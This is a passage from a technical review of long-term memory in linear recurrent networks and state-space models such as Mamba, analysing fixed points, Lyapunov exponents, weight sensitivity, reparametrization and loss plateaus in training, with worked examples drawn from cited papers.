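The linear analysis also fails for rounded arithmetic, because rounding is a nonlinear function of the state. The rule "multiply by 0.8 and round to the nearest whole number" has five stable states, from −2 to 2, and corrects errors of up to 0.1 in any of them. Floating-point numbers behave differently because the spacing between them shrinks as they approach zero, but rounding can still stop a slow decay. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, any decay factor between about 0.998 and 1 rounds to exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the factor must be within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 to round to 1. The original Mamba models used 32-bit arithmetic in pretraining, according to *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024). Rounding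 of the factor is therefore unlikely to matter much there.

### What Mamba's coefficients allow

How close Mamba's factors can come to 1 depends on the step size Δ. *Demystifying the Token Dynamics of Deep Selective State Space Models* (Vo, Pham and colleagues, 2024) gives it as Δ = ln(1 + e^z), where z is a learned linear function of the current input. For a component whose entry in A is −1, the factor exp(−Δ) equals 1/(1 + e^z), which is below 1 for every finite z and approaches 1 as z becomes very negative.

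A modest decrease in z therefore makes memory last much longer, but no finite z makes it perfect. Keeping half of a stored value for 1,000 steps requires a z of about −7.3. Keeping half for 10,000 steps requires about −9.6, and each further tenfold increase in steps lowers the required z by another 2.3.

In a working model, the gap shrinks at least exponentially. The vocabulary is finite and normalisation keeps the inputs to each layer within a bounded range, so z has a lowest value and every factor stays below some fixed number less than 1. Without that fixed bound, the factors could all be below 1 but approach it so quickly that their product stays above zero, and the gap would not disappear.

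For any finite weights and any constant input, a Mamba layer has exactly one fixed point, and that point is stable. Gradient descent therefore cannot push the layer across a bifurcation of its sequence dynamics. In exact arithmetic, and while the model reads text supplied from outside, the claim that attractors form during training is false for Mamba. Training can still move some of the factors that multiply the state at each step closer to 1, which lengthens the layer's memory smoothly.

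### Lyapunov exponents and frozen inputs

A fixed point describes a system whose rule stays the same, but a selective model's rule changes with every token, which makes the system non-autonomous. If the products P(T) shrink to zero, the natural counterpart of an attractor is a single trajectory that depends on the inputs and that every run on those inputs approaches.

Lyapunov exponents measure how fast runs from different starting states converge or diverge on the same input. For a linear recurrence, the largest exponent is the limit of (1/T) log‖P(T)‖ as T grows, where P(T) is the product of the first T transition matrices. If it is negative, all runs converge, however far apart they start. Marginally stable memory has an exponent of zero. Two runs of a linear recurrence on the same text always have the same exponents because they share P(T), whereas two runs of a nonlinear network can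 have different exponents if they end up in different basins.

Mamba's transition matrices are diagonal, so the logarithms add up, and a component with entry −a has a Lyapunov exponent equal to −a times the average step size. Halloran and colleagues use this to prove that the largest exponent is never positive, so small changes to a layer's state don't grow exponentially along the sequence. They also write that nearby trajectories ultimately converge whenever the exponent is zero or negative. This is too strong, because under the rule h(t+1) = h(t) the exponent is zero and the distance between two states never changes. Nearby trajectories do converge in Mamba when the step size has a positive minimum.

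The paper's experiments test something broader than its theorem, namely how much accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changes when a model runs in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic. Without fine-tuning, the average change across model sizes in one 16-bit format was 0.10 percentage points for Mamba and 0.13 for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. In bfloat16, the changes were 0.48 and 0.41. After fine-tuning, Mamba's changes were smaller than Pythia's in both formats. These results are weak evidence about the exponent itself, because test accuracy is a coarse measure of what happens to a hidden state and transformers have no recurrent state in which errors could build up. The theorem also doesn't address stability during training, although the paper's title includes the word "learners".

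A simpler method is to freeze the input by applying one token's transition matrix repeatedly and studying the resulting map as an ordinary dynamical system. This shows which tokens make a component keep its contents and which make it erase them, but it can mislead about real text. Suppose most tokens multiply a component by 0.99999, but a full stop multiplies it by 0.01. With the input frozen on an ordinary word, the component appears to keep its contents for about 100,000 steps. If every twentieth token is a full stop, only about 1% of the contents survives from one sentence to the next.

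The Lyapunov exponent accounts for the full stops, but it averages over time. Here it is about −0.23 per step, the same as for a component that loses a fifth of its contents at every token. Unlike that component, the one here keeps a value almost perfectly within a sentence, so the products over particular stretches of text matter as well as the long-run average.

When the matrices are not diagonal, freezing the input can even make the state appear to decay when it actually grows. Let one input send the state (u, v) to (2v, 0) and another send it to (0, 2u). If either input is frozen, every state reaches zero within two steps. But when the inputs alternate, (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), and the state quadruples every two steps. This can't happen in diagonal models such as Mamba, because the order in which their matrices are multiplied doesn't matter.

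### Which bifurcations survive without the nonlinear term

The piecewise-linear network that Eisenmann and colleagues studied becomes a linear recurrence when its matrix W is zero. The cases below are derived here from that linear rule and are not theorems from their paper. With a constant input absorbed into b, each component follows h(t+1) = a h(t) + b. If a is between −1 and 1, the only attractor is the fixed point b/(1 − a).

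| Critical value | At the critical value | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | Every state is fixed if b = 0; otherwise the state moves by b at each step | Gaps grow exponentially |
| a = −1 | Every state except b/2 alternates between two values | Gaps grow and change sign at each step |
| A complex pair of eigenvalues with magnitude 1 | States circle the fixed point without approaching it | States spiral outwards |

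As a approaches 1 with b nonzero, the fixed point goes to infinity, as it does in the degenerate transcritical bifurcation. At a = −1, the update takes h to b − h and then back to h, so every state lies on a two-step cycle, as in the degenerate flip. Complex eigenvalues of magnitude 1 give a center, which requires either a matrix that mixes components or a complex-valued state, because a real diagonal matrix has only real eigenvalues. Border-collision bifurcations cannot occur because a linear recurrence has no borders. Pitchfork and saddle-node bifurcations cannot occur either, because each produces two isolated fixed points for the same weights, which a linear recurrence cannot have.

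In every remaining case, there is no stable behavior past the bifurcation. A tanh unit, by contrast, keeps its two attractors at any weight above 1, so training can settle anywhere in a wide range. A linear component that has to store a value indefinitely needs a factor of exactly 1, and one that tracks parity needs a factor of −1 when the input bit is one and 1 when it is zero. These solutions are at the bifurcation point, and a small change in the weights moves the model off it.

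An error in the factor matters more on longer sequences. If the factor for a one is −0.999, a thousand ones reduce the state to 37 per cent of its size, which leaves its sign easy to read, but ten thousand reduce it to 0.0045 per cent. If the factor is −1.001, ten thousand ones enlarge the state about 22,000 times. The acceptable error is roughly inversely proportional to the sequence length, so a model can solve parity at its training length and still be too far from the exact solution to solve it on much longer strings.

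Whether a bifurcation occurs when a changes from positive to negative depends on the definition. At both a = 0.5 and a = −0.5, the component has one attractor, and the influence of past states decays equally fast. But states approach the fixed point from one side when a = 0.5 and alternate between sides when a = −0.5, so no continuous, reversible change of coordinates turns one system into the other. The two systems therefore belong to different topological classes, and by a strict definition a bifurcation occurs at a = 0, where each update completely erases the previous state. However, no attractor appears or disappears there, and the derivative of b/(1 − a) stays finite. A linear model being trained toward a parity solution may cross this point, and anyone who reports the crossing as a bifurcation should add that it creates no memory.

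### Convergence along depth

Vo and colleagues also use the terms convergence and divergence in their main results, but they treat depth as continuous time and follow each token's representation from layer to layer. Their simplified model keeps the selective layer and the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. It omits normalisation and convolution, uses the same weights at every depth, and, for the main theorems, represents each token as a single number.

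The first token shows how this works, because nothing precedes it. If x is its value and μ is the product of the layer's input and output weights, their equation reduces to

dx/dt = μ x³ Δ(x).

The cube arises because x enters three times, once as the signal and once through each of the input and output coefficients, which are computed from x. A layer that is linear in h along the sequence can therefore be strongly nonlinear in x along depth.

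If μ is negative, x shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√t. If μ is positive, x moves away from zero at a rate that depends on the step size Δ. When Δ gets smaller as x grows, x increases only logarithmically. When Δ gets larger, x reaches infinity at a finite depth. Vo and colleagues prove that, similarly, the tokens in a sequence either all converge to zero or diverge, with at least one reaching infinity at a finite depth in the fast case. For tokens with many components, they conjecture that the behaviour depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix that replaces μ.

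If μ changed sign during training, that would be a bifurcation along depth, since zero would gain or lose its stability. But the change would not create two attractors or show how long a hidden state retains information about an earlier token. Vo and colleagues found that models in the convergent regime performed worse, which makes μ useful for designing models. In an actual Mamba model, however, normalisation rescales the representation between layers.

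### Cells built to hold several states

Some researchers have put the missing multistability in by design. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, took the idea from biological neurons that can rest at either of two voltages. Their cell follows

h(t+1) = c h(t) + (1 − c) tanh(u + a h(t)),

where u is the weighted input. The gate c, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of change, and a, between 0 and 2, sets the strength of the feedback. With u = 0 the cell has one stable state for a up to 1 and two for a above 1, the same pitchfork as in the single tanh unit. The cell computes a afresh at every step from the input and its own state. It can therefore cross the bifurcation in the middle of a sequence, with its weights unchanged.

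Vecoven and colleagues tested the bistable cell on a task in which the network reads a stream of random numbers and must output the first one at the end. Guessing gives a mean squared error of about 1. At 300 steps, the error was 0.0013 for the bistable cell, 0.67 for a gated recurrent unit and 1.0 for an LSTM, another standard gated network. At 600 steps, the bistable cell's error rose to 0.16, but the error of a version whose gates also used the states of neighbouring cells stayed at 0.0005. These figures are averages over only three runs, though the differences at these lengths are large.

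A nonlinear recurrence is normally slower because it has to run one step after another. A linear one allows a parallel scan, which combines the updates in pairs and finishes in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. But some nonlinear recurrences can also be trained in parallel. Farsang and Grosu (2025), in *Parallelization of Non-linear State-Space Models*, force the Jacobian of a nonlinear recurrence to be diagonal and can then solve the whole sequence in parallel. Despite the name, their model falls outside the definition of a state-space model used here, and the argument against multistability does not cover it. Whether it develops several attractors in training is an empirical question.

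De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizable memory recurrent units*, took another route to a parallel cell with lasting memory. They imagined a bistable cell that settles completely between one input and the next, and approximated the state it would settle in. For an input x, a threshold β and two allowed states ±α, the approximation is

- α · sign(x) if |x| ≥ β,
- α · sign(h + x/β) if |x| < β.

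The second line corrects errors. With α = 1 and x = 0, a state of 0.9 goes back to 1. De Geeter and colleagues then replaced this line with "keep h", reasoning that h is always α or −α, so a weak input leaves it unchanged. This makes the cell compatible with the parallel scan, and they prove that it is now a linear recurrence whose coefficient is 0 or 1. But the change removes the error correction, so a state of 0.9 now stays at 0.9.

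The write operation of De Geeter and colleagues' Bistable Memory Recurrent Unit (BMRU) produces only two values, but its hold operation preserves any value, so the unit is not bistable in the sense of having two attractors on the real line. They write that all recurrences linear in the state, including SSMs, have a single stable state. That is true when the coefficients stay below 1 in magnitude, but their own cell is an exception because its coefficient can equal 1. The distinction matters in a noisy analogue circuit but hardly at all on a digital computer, where copying a number introduces no error. For analogue circuits, the designers intend to build the cell from Schmitt triggers, electronic switches with two physically stable states, so the hardware would have the attractors that the trained equations lack.

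The BMRU can hold information for a long time. De Geeter and colleagues compared it with the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), a simple linear model. In the form given in *Parallel Scan Recurrent Neural Quantum States for Scalable Variational Monte Carlo* (2026), the LRU multiplies each component of its state by exp(−e^ν + i e^θ), with learned ν and θ, so the state rotates and always shrinks. On a similar copying task, both models succeeded at 100 steps. At 300 steps, the BMRU's error was still near zero, while the LRU's was 0.99. A BMRU trained on 100 steps also worked at 100,000, provided the input noise was too weak to trigger a write.

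Initialization, as well as architecture, contributed to the LRU's failure at 300 steps. Its factors had magnitudes of at most 0.99 when training began, and 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05, so very little signal reached the end of the sequence at first. De Geeter and colleagues also say they did not tune the models for best performance. The two kinds of memory have different strengths. On handwritten digits presented as a shuffled stream of pixels, two-layer models reached 90 per cent accuracy with the BMRU and 96 per cent with the LRU. When 1,216 black pixels followed each image, accuracy fell to 83 and 55 per cent. A model that combined both cells reached 95 per cent without the extra pixels and 87 per cent with them.

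The BMRU also blocks gradients whenever it writes. The derivative of the new state with respect to the old one is 1 while the cell holds its state but 0 when it writes, so no learning signal passes further back along the recurrence. Brandoit, Fyon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Performance and Learning Stability of Parallelizable RNNs*, changed the write operation so that it keeps a fraction ε of the old state and adds α or −α to it. Setting ε = 0 gives the original BMRU, and setting ε = 1 gives a counter that moves up or down in steps of α. On digits presented pixel by pixel, the accuracy of a single layer of 32 cells rose from about 30 per cent at ε = 0 to 96 per cent at ε = 1.

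The appendix by Brandoit and colleagues shows that every possible state is a fixed point while the cell holds, although they call the multiples of α "stable attractors". The fraction ε therefore controls how much of both errors and gradients survives each write. At ε = 0, one write removes any error in the old state and all of the gradient. At ε = 0.5, ten writes reduce both to about 0.1 per cent. At ε = 1, both survive in full. So, unlike a nonlinear latch, the cell never corrects an error while keeping the memory.

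Setting ε to −1 gives the parity solution. Each 1 in the string then changes h to α − h, so every state lies on a two-step cycle, as at a = −1 in the table, and neither answer has an attractor. A layer with a single such cell, trained on strings of 50 to 400 bits, still classified test strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly, while the versions with ε of 0 or more failed.

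## Theory of long memory in linear recurrences: sensitivity in place of vanishing gradients

Once a linear recurrence has a long memory, its gradients no longer vanish, but training can still be difficult. Researchers have used "curse of memory" for at least three different problems, none of which involves a new attractor forming. Training may stall before the model acquires a long memory, the weights may end up so close to the edge of stability that a small change makes the recurrence unstable, or the hidden state may become extremely sensitive to the weights.

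### Plateaus before a long memory forms

Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, coined the phrase. They studied linear networks in continuous time, where the target output is a weighted sum of past inputs and ρ(s) is the weight on the input from s time units ago. A diagonal network with m units can only produce weights of the form

c₁ exp(−w₁s) + … + c_m exp(−w_m s),

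so training has to fit ρ with a sum of decaying exponentials.

If ρ decays like 1/s^(1+ω), a width of order ω ε^(−1/ω) is enough to reduce the error to ε. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10 units when ω = 1, 2,500 when ω = 0.25 and a billion when ω = 0.1. This is an upper bound on the width needed, and although Li and colleagues describe the large width as a requirement, they leave the matching lower bound to future work.

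Li and colleagues have a firmer result on training. The derivative of the loss with respect to a decay rate w weights the remaining error at delay s by s·exp(−ws). Suppose the network already fits the target at short delays and misses only a bump at delay 100. For a unit with w = 0.1, the weighting there is about 0.0045. If the bump is at delay 200 instead, the weighting is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the gradient almost disappears while the loss stays large. For a bump at delay 1/ω, they prove that the time needed to change the loss by a small fixed amount grows at least as fast as ω² exp(c/ω), for some positive constant c. They assume white-noise input (independent random values), infinitely small training steps and a starting point that already fits the short delays.

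In their experiments, gradient descent on a linear network made quick progress when the target was a few decaying exponentials. When the target had a long, oscillating memory, the loss plateaued for a long time before falling. A tanh network also plateaued while learning the nonlinear Lorenz 96 system, even with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size to the size of its recent gradients. The linear case is more informative here because a linear recurrence cannot have two separate attractors, so the loss can plateau and then drop without a bifurcation that creates them.

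### Memory near the edge of stability

Wang and Xue (2023), in *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory*, measured memory by how fast the output is still changing at time t after a constant input is switched on at time zero. They proved that a stack of linear recurrent layers with nonlinear functions between them can approximate any bounded, continuous, causal map between sequences, but that this measure decays exponentially in any stable stack. They state the stability condition as eigenvalues "bounded by 1", but the bound has to be strict because a unit with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 keeps changing at the same rate.

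Exponential decay alone restricts memory very little, since a factor of 0.99999 per step preserves 90 per cent of a stored value over 10,000 steps. Wang and Li (2024), in *StableSSM*, therefore asked what a model can remember if its accuracy must hold under small changes to the weights. In continuous time a component follows dh/dt = λh plus an input, and it is stable only if λ is negative. If every weight may shift by up to β, λ must be below −β, so the memory decays at least as fast as exp(−βt). They prove that this limit holds however wide the model is, provided its weights and states stay bounded. Fitting a target whose memory decays more slowly than any exponential pushes the values of λ towards zero, where even a small change to the weights can make the model unstable.

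Their remedy is to set λ = −exp(w) and train w instead of λ. Suppose λ is −0.01, so w ≈ −4.6. Adding 0.02 to λ makes it positive, and the state then grows without bound. Adding 0.02 to w changes λ by about 2 per cent, and no change in w can make λ positive. Wang and Li prove that such a reparametrization makes the approximation of linear targets robust to changes in the recurrent weights. Replacing exp(w) with the softplus function, ln(1 + exp(w)), also works.

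They also designed their own form for discrete time, with the factor 1 − 1/(w² + 0.5), which keeps their bound on the gradient proportional to w. On handwritten digits, models that trained λ directly stayed at chance level at low learning rates and diverged at high ones. At a rate of 0.005, the exponential, softplus and new forms all reached a test loss of about 0.024. At 0.05, their losses were 0.87, 0.80 and 0.09, respectively. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the reported spreads are consistent with one failed run for each of the two older forms. The comparison strongly supports reparametrization but gives only weak evidence for preferring one form over another.

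### Growing sensitivity to the weights

Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, studied what happens once the network does have a long memory. Take one unit with a factor a between 0 and 1,

h(t+1) = a h(t) + x(t),

where the inputs are white noise with variance 1. Written out, the state is x(t−1) + a x(t−2) + a² x(t−3) + …, so its variance is 1 + a² + a⁴ + … = 1/(1 − a²).

Let s(t) be the derivative of h(t) with respect to a. Differentiating the update gives s(t+1) = a s(t) + h(t). The state goes through the same filter a second time, and the result is

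s(t) = x(t−2) + 2a x(t−3) + 3a² x(t−4) + …

The mean square of s is therefore 1 + 4a² + 9a⁴ + … = (1 + a²)/(1 − a²)³. It grows much faster than the variance of the state.

| a | Memory length, 1/(1 − a) | Variance of the state | Mean squared sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 264 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 251,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 million |

Raising a by 0.001 changes the state by about 0.7 per cent of its typical size at a = 0.9 and by about 7 per cent at a = 0.99. The recurrence is stable in both cases. The sensitivity grows because a multiplies the state at every step, and a longer memory keeps the effects of more steps.

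Correlated inputs make the problem worse. If the input is always 1, the derivative settles at 1/(1 − a)², as near the degenerate transcritical bifurcation, and its square at a = 0.99 is 100 million. (One general formula in Zucchet and Orvieto's appendix has 1 − |λ| where the derivation requires 1 − |λ|². The version in their main text is correct.)

For long memories, the mean squared sensitivity is about a quarter of the cube of the memory length, so the typical derivative grows as the memory length to the power 3/2. Hazelden and Shea-Brown found the same exponent near a pitchfork bifurcation, where it came from the linear growth (1 + μ)^t alone, so the exponent does not prove that an attractor has formed. A single dominant direction in the gradient does not prove this either, because a diagonal linear layer can produce one. If one factor is 0.99 and the others are 0.9, the squared sensitivity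 to that one factor is about 950 times the squared sensitivity to any other.

Zucchet and Orvieto study the effect on training in a simple case where one unit, the student, learns to copy the states of another, the teacher. The loss is half the mean squared difference between their states. At the solution, the curvature of the loss equals the mean squared sensitivity, and gradient descent is stable there only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature. That limit is 0.0076 for a teacher with factor 0.9 and 0.000008 for one with factor 0.99. The loss is much flatter far from the solution, while the student's memory is still short. If the student starts at a = 0 and the teacher's factor is 0.99, the gradient is about 1, so the first step at the highest stable rate changes a by only 0.000008.

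### Normalization and reparametrization

Two changes together remove this growth in the simple case. The first multiplies the inputs by √(1 − a²), which keeps the variance of the state at 1 for every a. If training treats that multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient, the mean squared sensitivity drops to (1 + a²)/(1 − a²)², which is still 5,000 at a = 0.99. The second change sets a = tanh(ω) and trains ω. Because da/dω = 1 − a², the mean squared sensitivity to ω is 1 + a², which lies between 1 and 2 however long the memory is.

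The state depends on a as much as before, but equal steps in ω produce ever smaller steps in a as a approaches 1. The LRU uses the same input normalization and an exponential form for the factor, which behaves similarly near 1. The cancellation is exact only for white noise. With a constant input and a = 0.99, the square of the normalized state is still 199.

Sensitivity is harder to control when the recurrent factor is complex. A complex factor has a magnitude, which sets how fast the state decays, and an angle, which sets how far the state rotates at each step. As the magnitude approaches 1, the sensitivity to the angle also explodes. Zucchet and Orvieto derived a rescaling of the angle that cancels this growth at the solution, but showed that it makes learning worse. In their example, the teacher had magnitude 0.99 and rotated by 1.8 degrees per step, while the student started at 45 degrees.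 With the rescaled angle, the student moved into a flat valley that led only indirectly to the solution. Without rescaling, Adam could optimize the steep loss. Linear networks that solve parity by rotating their state also have to learn a precise angle, so they may have the same difficulty.

### Why diagonal networks train more easily

Zucchet and Orvieto next trained larger students, with 64 hidden units, using Adam for 10,000 steps on sequences of length 300. The teachers were random linear networks with 10 hidden units and eigenvalues whose magnitudes were close to a chosen value between 0.32 and 0.99. As the teacher's memory lengthened, a linear network with a dense transition matrix came to perform much worse than the LRU, which had about a tenth as many parameters.

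In an ablation at magnitude 0.99, most of the improvement came from restricting the dense matrix to small blocks along its diagonal, rather than from normalization or reparametrization, the more obvious explanations. Blocks of 2 × 2 or 4 × 4 were enough, although the restriction slightly reduces what the network can express. Small blocks can still mix components, which a linear network needs to track permutations whose order matters.

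To find out why the blocks helped, they computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, in networks with four hidden units. At the solution, the dense network and the complex diagonal one had almost the same curvatures, including some very large ones, so diagonal structure does not reduce the sensitivity. But in the diagonal network each steep direction involves only a few weights, and Adam can take small steps in those and larger ones elsewhere. In the dense network each steep direction involves many weights, so Adam has to take small steps in almost all of them. The advantage of diagonal structure therefore depends on the optimiser. It also shrinks when many eigenvalues lie close together, because their effects on the output overlap, and reparametrization then matters more.

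They also checked the theory on text, but only at initialization. Networks of four blocks, with 256 units per layer, took 512-token passages from Wikipedia as input and predicted the next token's embedding. As the factors moved closer to 1, gradients in a plain complex diagonal network grew, most of all for the recurrent weights. In the LRU, only the gradients for the angles grew. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU) initialized for long memory, the gradients stayed roughly constant. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations, limited the overall gradient in the plain network, but Zucchet and Orvieto suspect that it removes the learning signal for components with short memories.

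They call white noise a good first approximation to these text inputs, but their fit implies that it is a poor one for components with long memories, where even weak correlations in the text dominate the state's variance if they decay slowly. The fit has an uncorrelated part of size 0.332 and a much smaller part, of size 0.044, whose correlation falls by only 0.3 per cent per token. Putting both into their formula at a = 0.99 gives a contribution to the variance of about 17 from the uncorrelated part and about 340 from the slow part.

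### A latch compared with a linear memory

The table compares a tanh unit with linear units. The tanh unit has a recurrent weight of 2 and rests near its stable point at 0.96. The linear units store a value of 1 and receive no further input.

| After 100 steps | Tanh latch | Linear, a = 0.99 | Linear, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a small early disturbance, and of the gradient, that survives | About 10⁻⁷⁸ | 0.37 | 1 |
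| Derivative of the state with respect to the recurrent weight | 0.1 | 37 | 100 |

Gradient descent has trouble finding a latch over a long gap, but once found, a latch tolerates both imprecise weights and noise in the state. A linear memory gives gradient descent a usable signal but does not correct errors. As the memory gets longer, it tolerates less error in the weights.

### Sensitivity through Mamba's gate

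The factor a has been constant so far, but in Mamba the corresponding factor, exp(−Δ|A|), varies with the input because the step size Δ = ln(1 + exp(z)) depends on the input through z. Zucchet and Orvieto say their theory does not strictly cover this case. They expect the same qualitative behaviour because each component still evolves separately, but they neither prove this nor test Mamba. Their closest evidence comes from a simplified GRU at initialization, where replacing the changing gates with constants still predicted the sensitivities well.

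A short calculation, made here rather than in their paper, suggests that the behaviour changes when the gate is nearly closed. Suppose one channel stores the value 1 and holds it for T steps, with a small Δ at each step and nothing new written. The value left at the end is exp(−u), where u = TΔ|A|. A small change in the gate's bias shifts z by the same amount at every step. When Δ is small, Δ = ln(1 + exp(z)) is almost equal to exp(z), so the derivatives of Δ and u with respect to this shift are about Δ and u themselves. The derivative of the final state therefore has a magnitude of about u·exp(−u).

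| u | Share of the value kept | Sensitivity to z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The number of steps matters only through u, so the sensitivity never exceeds 0.37, however long the memory. The gate works as a built-in reparametrization. But the sensitivity also goes to zero as holding becomes perfect, which brings back part of the old trade-off. A channel that holds almost perfectly is robust to small weight changes and gives those weights little gradient, as a latch does. It differs from a latch in that it still passes nearly the whole gradient back to the stored value and does not correct errors in the state.

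The weak gradient slows training. Suppose the loss is half the squared difference between the final value and 1, and gradient descent with very small steps adjusts only z. When u is small, it decreases at a rate proportional to u³, so after a long training time τ, u is proportional to 1/√τ. Reducing the fraction of the stored value that is lost to 0.1 per cent therefore takes about a hundred times as long as reducing it to 1 per cent. The memory lengthens smoothly. Adam would lessen the slowdown, because it takes relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients.

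The calculation still works if Δ varies between steps but stays small; u is then |A| times the sum of the step sizes. For |A| = 1, *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) writes the factor as 1 − g, where g is the sigmoid of z, and the sensitivity is then exactly T g (1 − g)^T. New input during the interval need not change the result much. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) treats each exact update as a weighted average of the old state and an equilibrium value set by the input. If that equilibrium stays at c, the sensitivity is |1 − c| u·exp(−u), which has the same shape. However, Mamba's released code uses a different input term. Also, changing the gate's input weights, unlike changing its bias, can raise z at some tokens and lower it at others, so that the effects partly cancel.

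*Sessa* (2026) uses the term "failed freeze time" when the average Δ over every relevant interval stays above some positive constant. Then u grows at least in proportion to distance, and the memory decays exponentially.

*MMA* (2025) claims more broadly that gradients in Mamba vanish exponentially with sequence length and can also explode. In a working model the decay is exponential, but it can be too slow to matter over a training sequence. Gradients can't explode along the recurrence, because each step multiplies them by a factor below 1. How slow the decay can be depends on the formula for Δ. Softplus sets no limit, but *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* also considers a formula that keeps Δ above a set minimum, which limits how long a channel can hold a value for a given A.

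## Solvable models of training: loss plateaus from saddle points in weight space

Gradient descent is itself a dynamical system, whose state is the full set of weights. Its fixed points are the points where the gradient is zero, because the weights stop moving there. A fixed point is a saddle if the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Weights that start near a saddle leave it slowly because the gradient there is tiny, so the loss barely changes. As they move further away, the gradient grows and the loss drops. In a few models, the whole loss curve can be calculated exactly, and it shows plateaus and drops without any new attractor forming in the hidden state.

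### One mode of a two-layer network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, studied a feedforward network that multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn. The network can represent only linear maps, but its training is nonlinear because gradient descent adjusts the two matrices separately.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlations between inputs and targets split into independent modes. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, with a strength s. Suppose the weights line up with these patterns. Each mode then has one weight a into the hidden layer and one weight b out of it, and its loss is ½(s − ab)². With very small training steps,

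τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where t is training time and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The point a = b = 0 is a fixed point. Close to it, ab is negligible, so the sum a + b grows like exp(st/τ) while the difference a − b shrinks at the same rate. That makes it a saddle, and it also justifies setting a = b after a short time. The product u = ab then follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

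whose solution is the sigmoid u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) exp(−2st/τ)), with u₀ the starting value.

With s = 1 and u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the product takes 5.8τ to reach 0.1, while the loss falls by only 19 per cent. In the next 2.2τ, the product reaches 0.9 and the loss falls to 1 per cent of its starting value. Starting from u₀ = 10⁻¹² lengthens the first stage to 12.7τ but leaves the second at 2.2τ. A single layer with one weight w follows τ dw/dt = s − w, so its loss falls fastest at the start and has no plateau.

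The network learns stronger modes first because a mode's strength s multiplies its growth rate. With two modes of strength 2 and 1, both starting at 10⁻⁶, the stronger one is half learned at 3.6τ and the weaker one at 6.9τ. The total loss starts at 2.5, drops to about 0.5, stays near that value for a while and then drops again. Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that networks with tanh units followed similar curves on a hierarchical dataset, although they warn that this probably depends on the problem. None of these networks carries a hidden state along a sequence, so a hidden-state bifurcation can't cause the plateau.

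### Learning to integrate noise

*Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) does a recurrent version of this calculation. The network has N units and runs in continuous time. Without recurrent input, each unit decays at rate 1, and a recurrent weight matrix W can slow that decay. White noise enters through a vector of read-in weights, and a vector of read-out weights produces the output. The target is a leaky running total of past noise, in which the input from t time units ago has weight exp(−c\*t). With c\* = 0.2, the network has to retain its input for about 5 time units, and one eigenvalue of W/√N has to become 0.8.

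All weights start as random numbers with standard deviation σ. The eigenvalues of W/√N then fill a disc of radius σ around zero, which physicists call the bulk. In the first phase of training, alignment, the read-in and read-out vectors follow the same equations as a and b near the saddle. Each feeds the growth of the other at rate γ/(1 + c\*), where γ is a constant in the scaling of the output, and their difference dies out. Both come to point along the average of their starting directions. Their product drives W, which gains a growing component along that one direction and hence a single outlier eigenvalue. The outlier leaves the bulk at about

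(1 + c\*)/(2γ) · ln(1 + 4(1 + c\*)/σ).

For c\* = 0.2 and γ = 1, this time is 0.6 × ln 25 ≈ 1.93 when σ = 0.2, and 0.6 × ln 241 ≈ 3.29 when σ = 0.02. Every further tenfold reduction in σ adds about 1.4. The formula assumes the weights are still small when the outlier escapes. This is reasonable at σ = 0.02, because the product of the read-in and read-out scales is then about 0.05, compared with a final value of 1. At σ = 0.2 the same approximation gives 0.5, so the 1.93 is rough.

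After alignment two numbers are enough to describe the network: the common scale u of the read-in and read-out weights, and the decay rate c of the slow mode, which is 1 minus the outlier eigenvalue. The network weights an input from t units ago by u² exp(−ct), and the loss is

L = u⁴/(2c) − 2u²/(c + c\*) + 1/(2c\*).

Gradient descent gives

du/ds = u [1/(c + c\*) − u²/(2c)],

dc/ds = u² [u²/(4c²) − 1/(c + c\*)²],

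where s is now training time. (These are in the same units as the escape time. Bordelon and colleagues print this pair with an extra factor of 2, which changes the speed but not the path, so their times for the two phases don't add up directly.) The pair has a stable fixed point at u = 1 and c = c\*, where the network reproduces the target exactly.

The memory lengthens smoothly on the way there. The table lists the lowest loss possible for any u at a given c, with c\* = 0.2. The loss is 2.5 when u is near zero.

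| Decay rate c | Memory length 1/c | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 |

More than half of the loss can therefore disappear before the memory gets any longer, just because the output reaches a sensible size.

For every c above zero, the state without input decays to a single resting point, so the network has one attractor before the plateau, during the drop in loss and at the end of training. Bordelon and colleagues describe the end point as a detuned line attractor. In a tuned one, c would be exactly zero, but here the state decays towards zero, losing 63 per cent of its value in 5 time units. They also write that learning "sculpts the topology" of the network's dynamics, which is too strong for this case because stable linear systems of the same dimension in continuous time all have the same topology, whatever their decay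 rates.

### The limit of perfect memory

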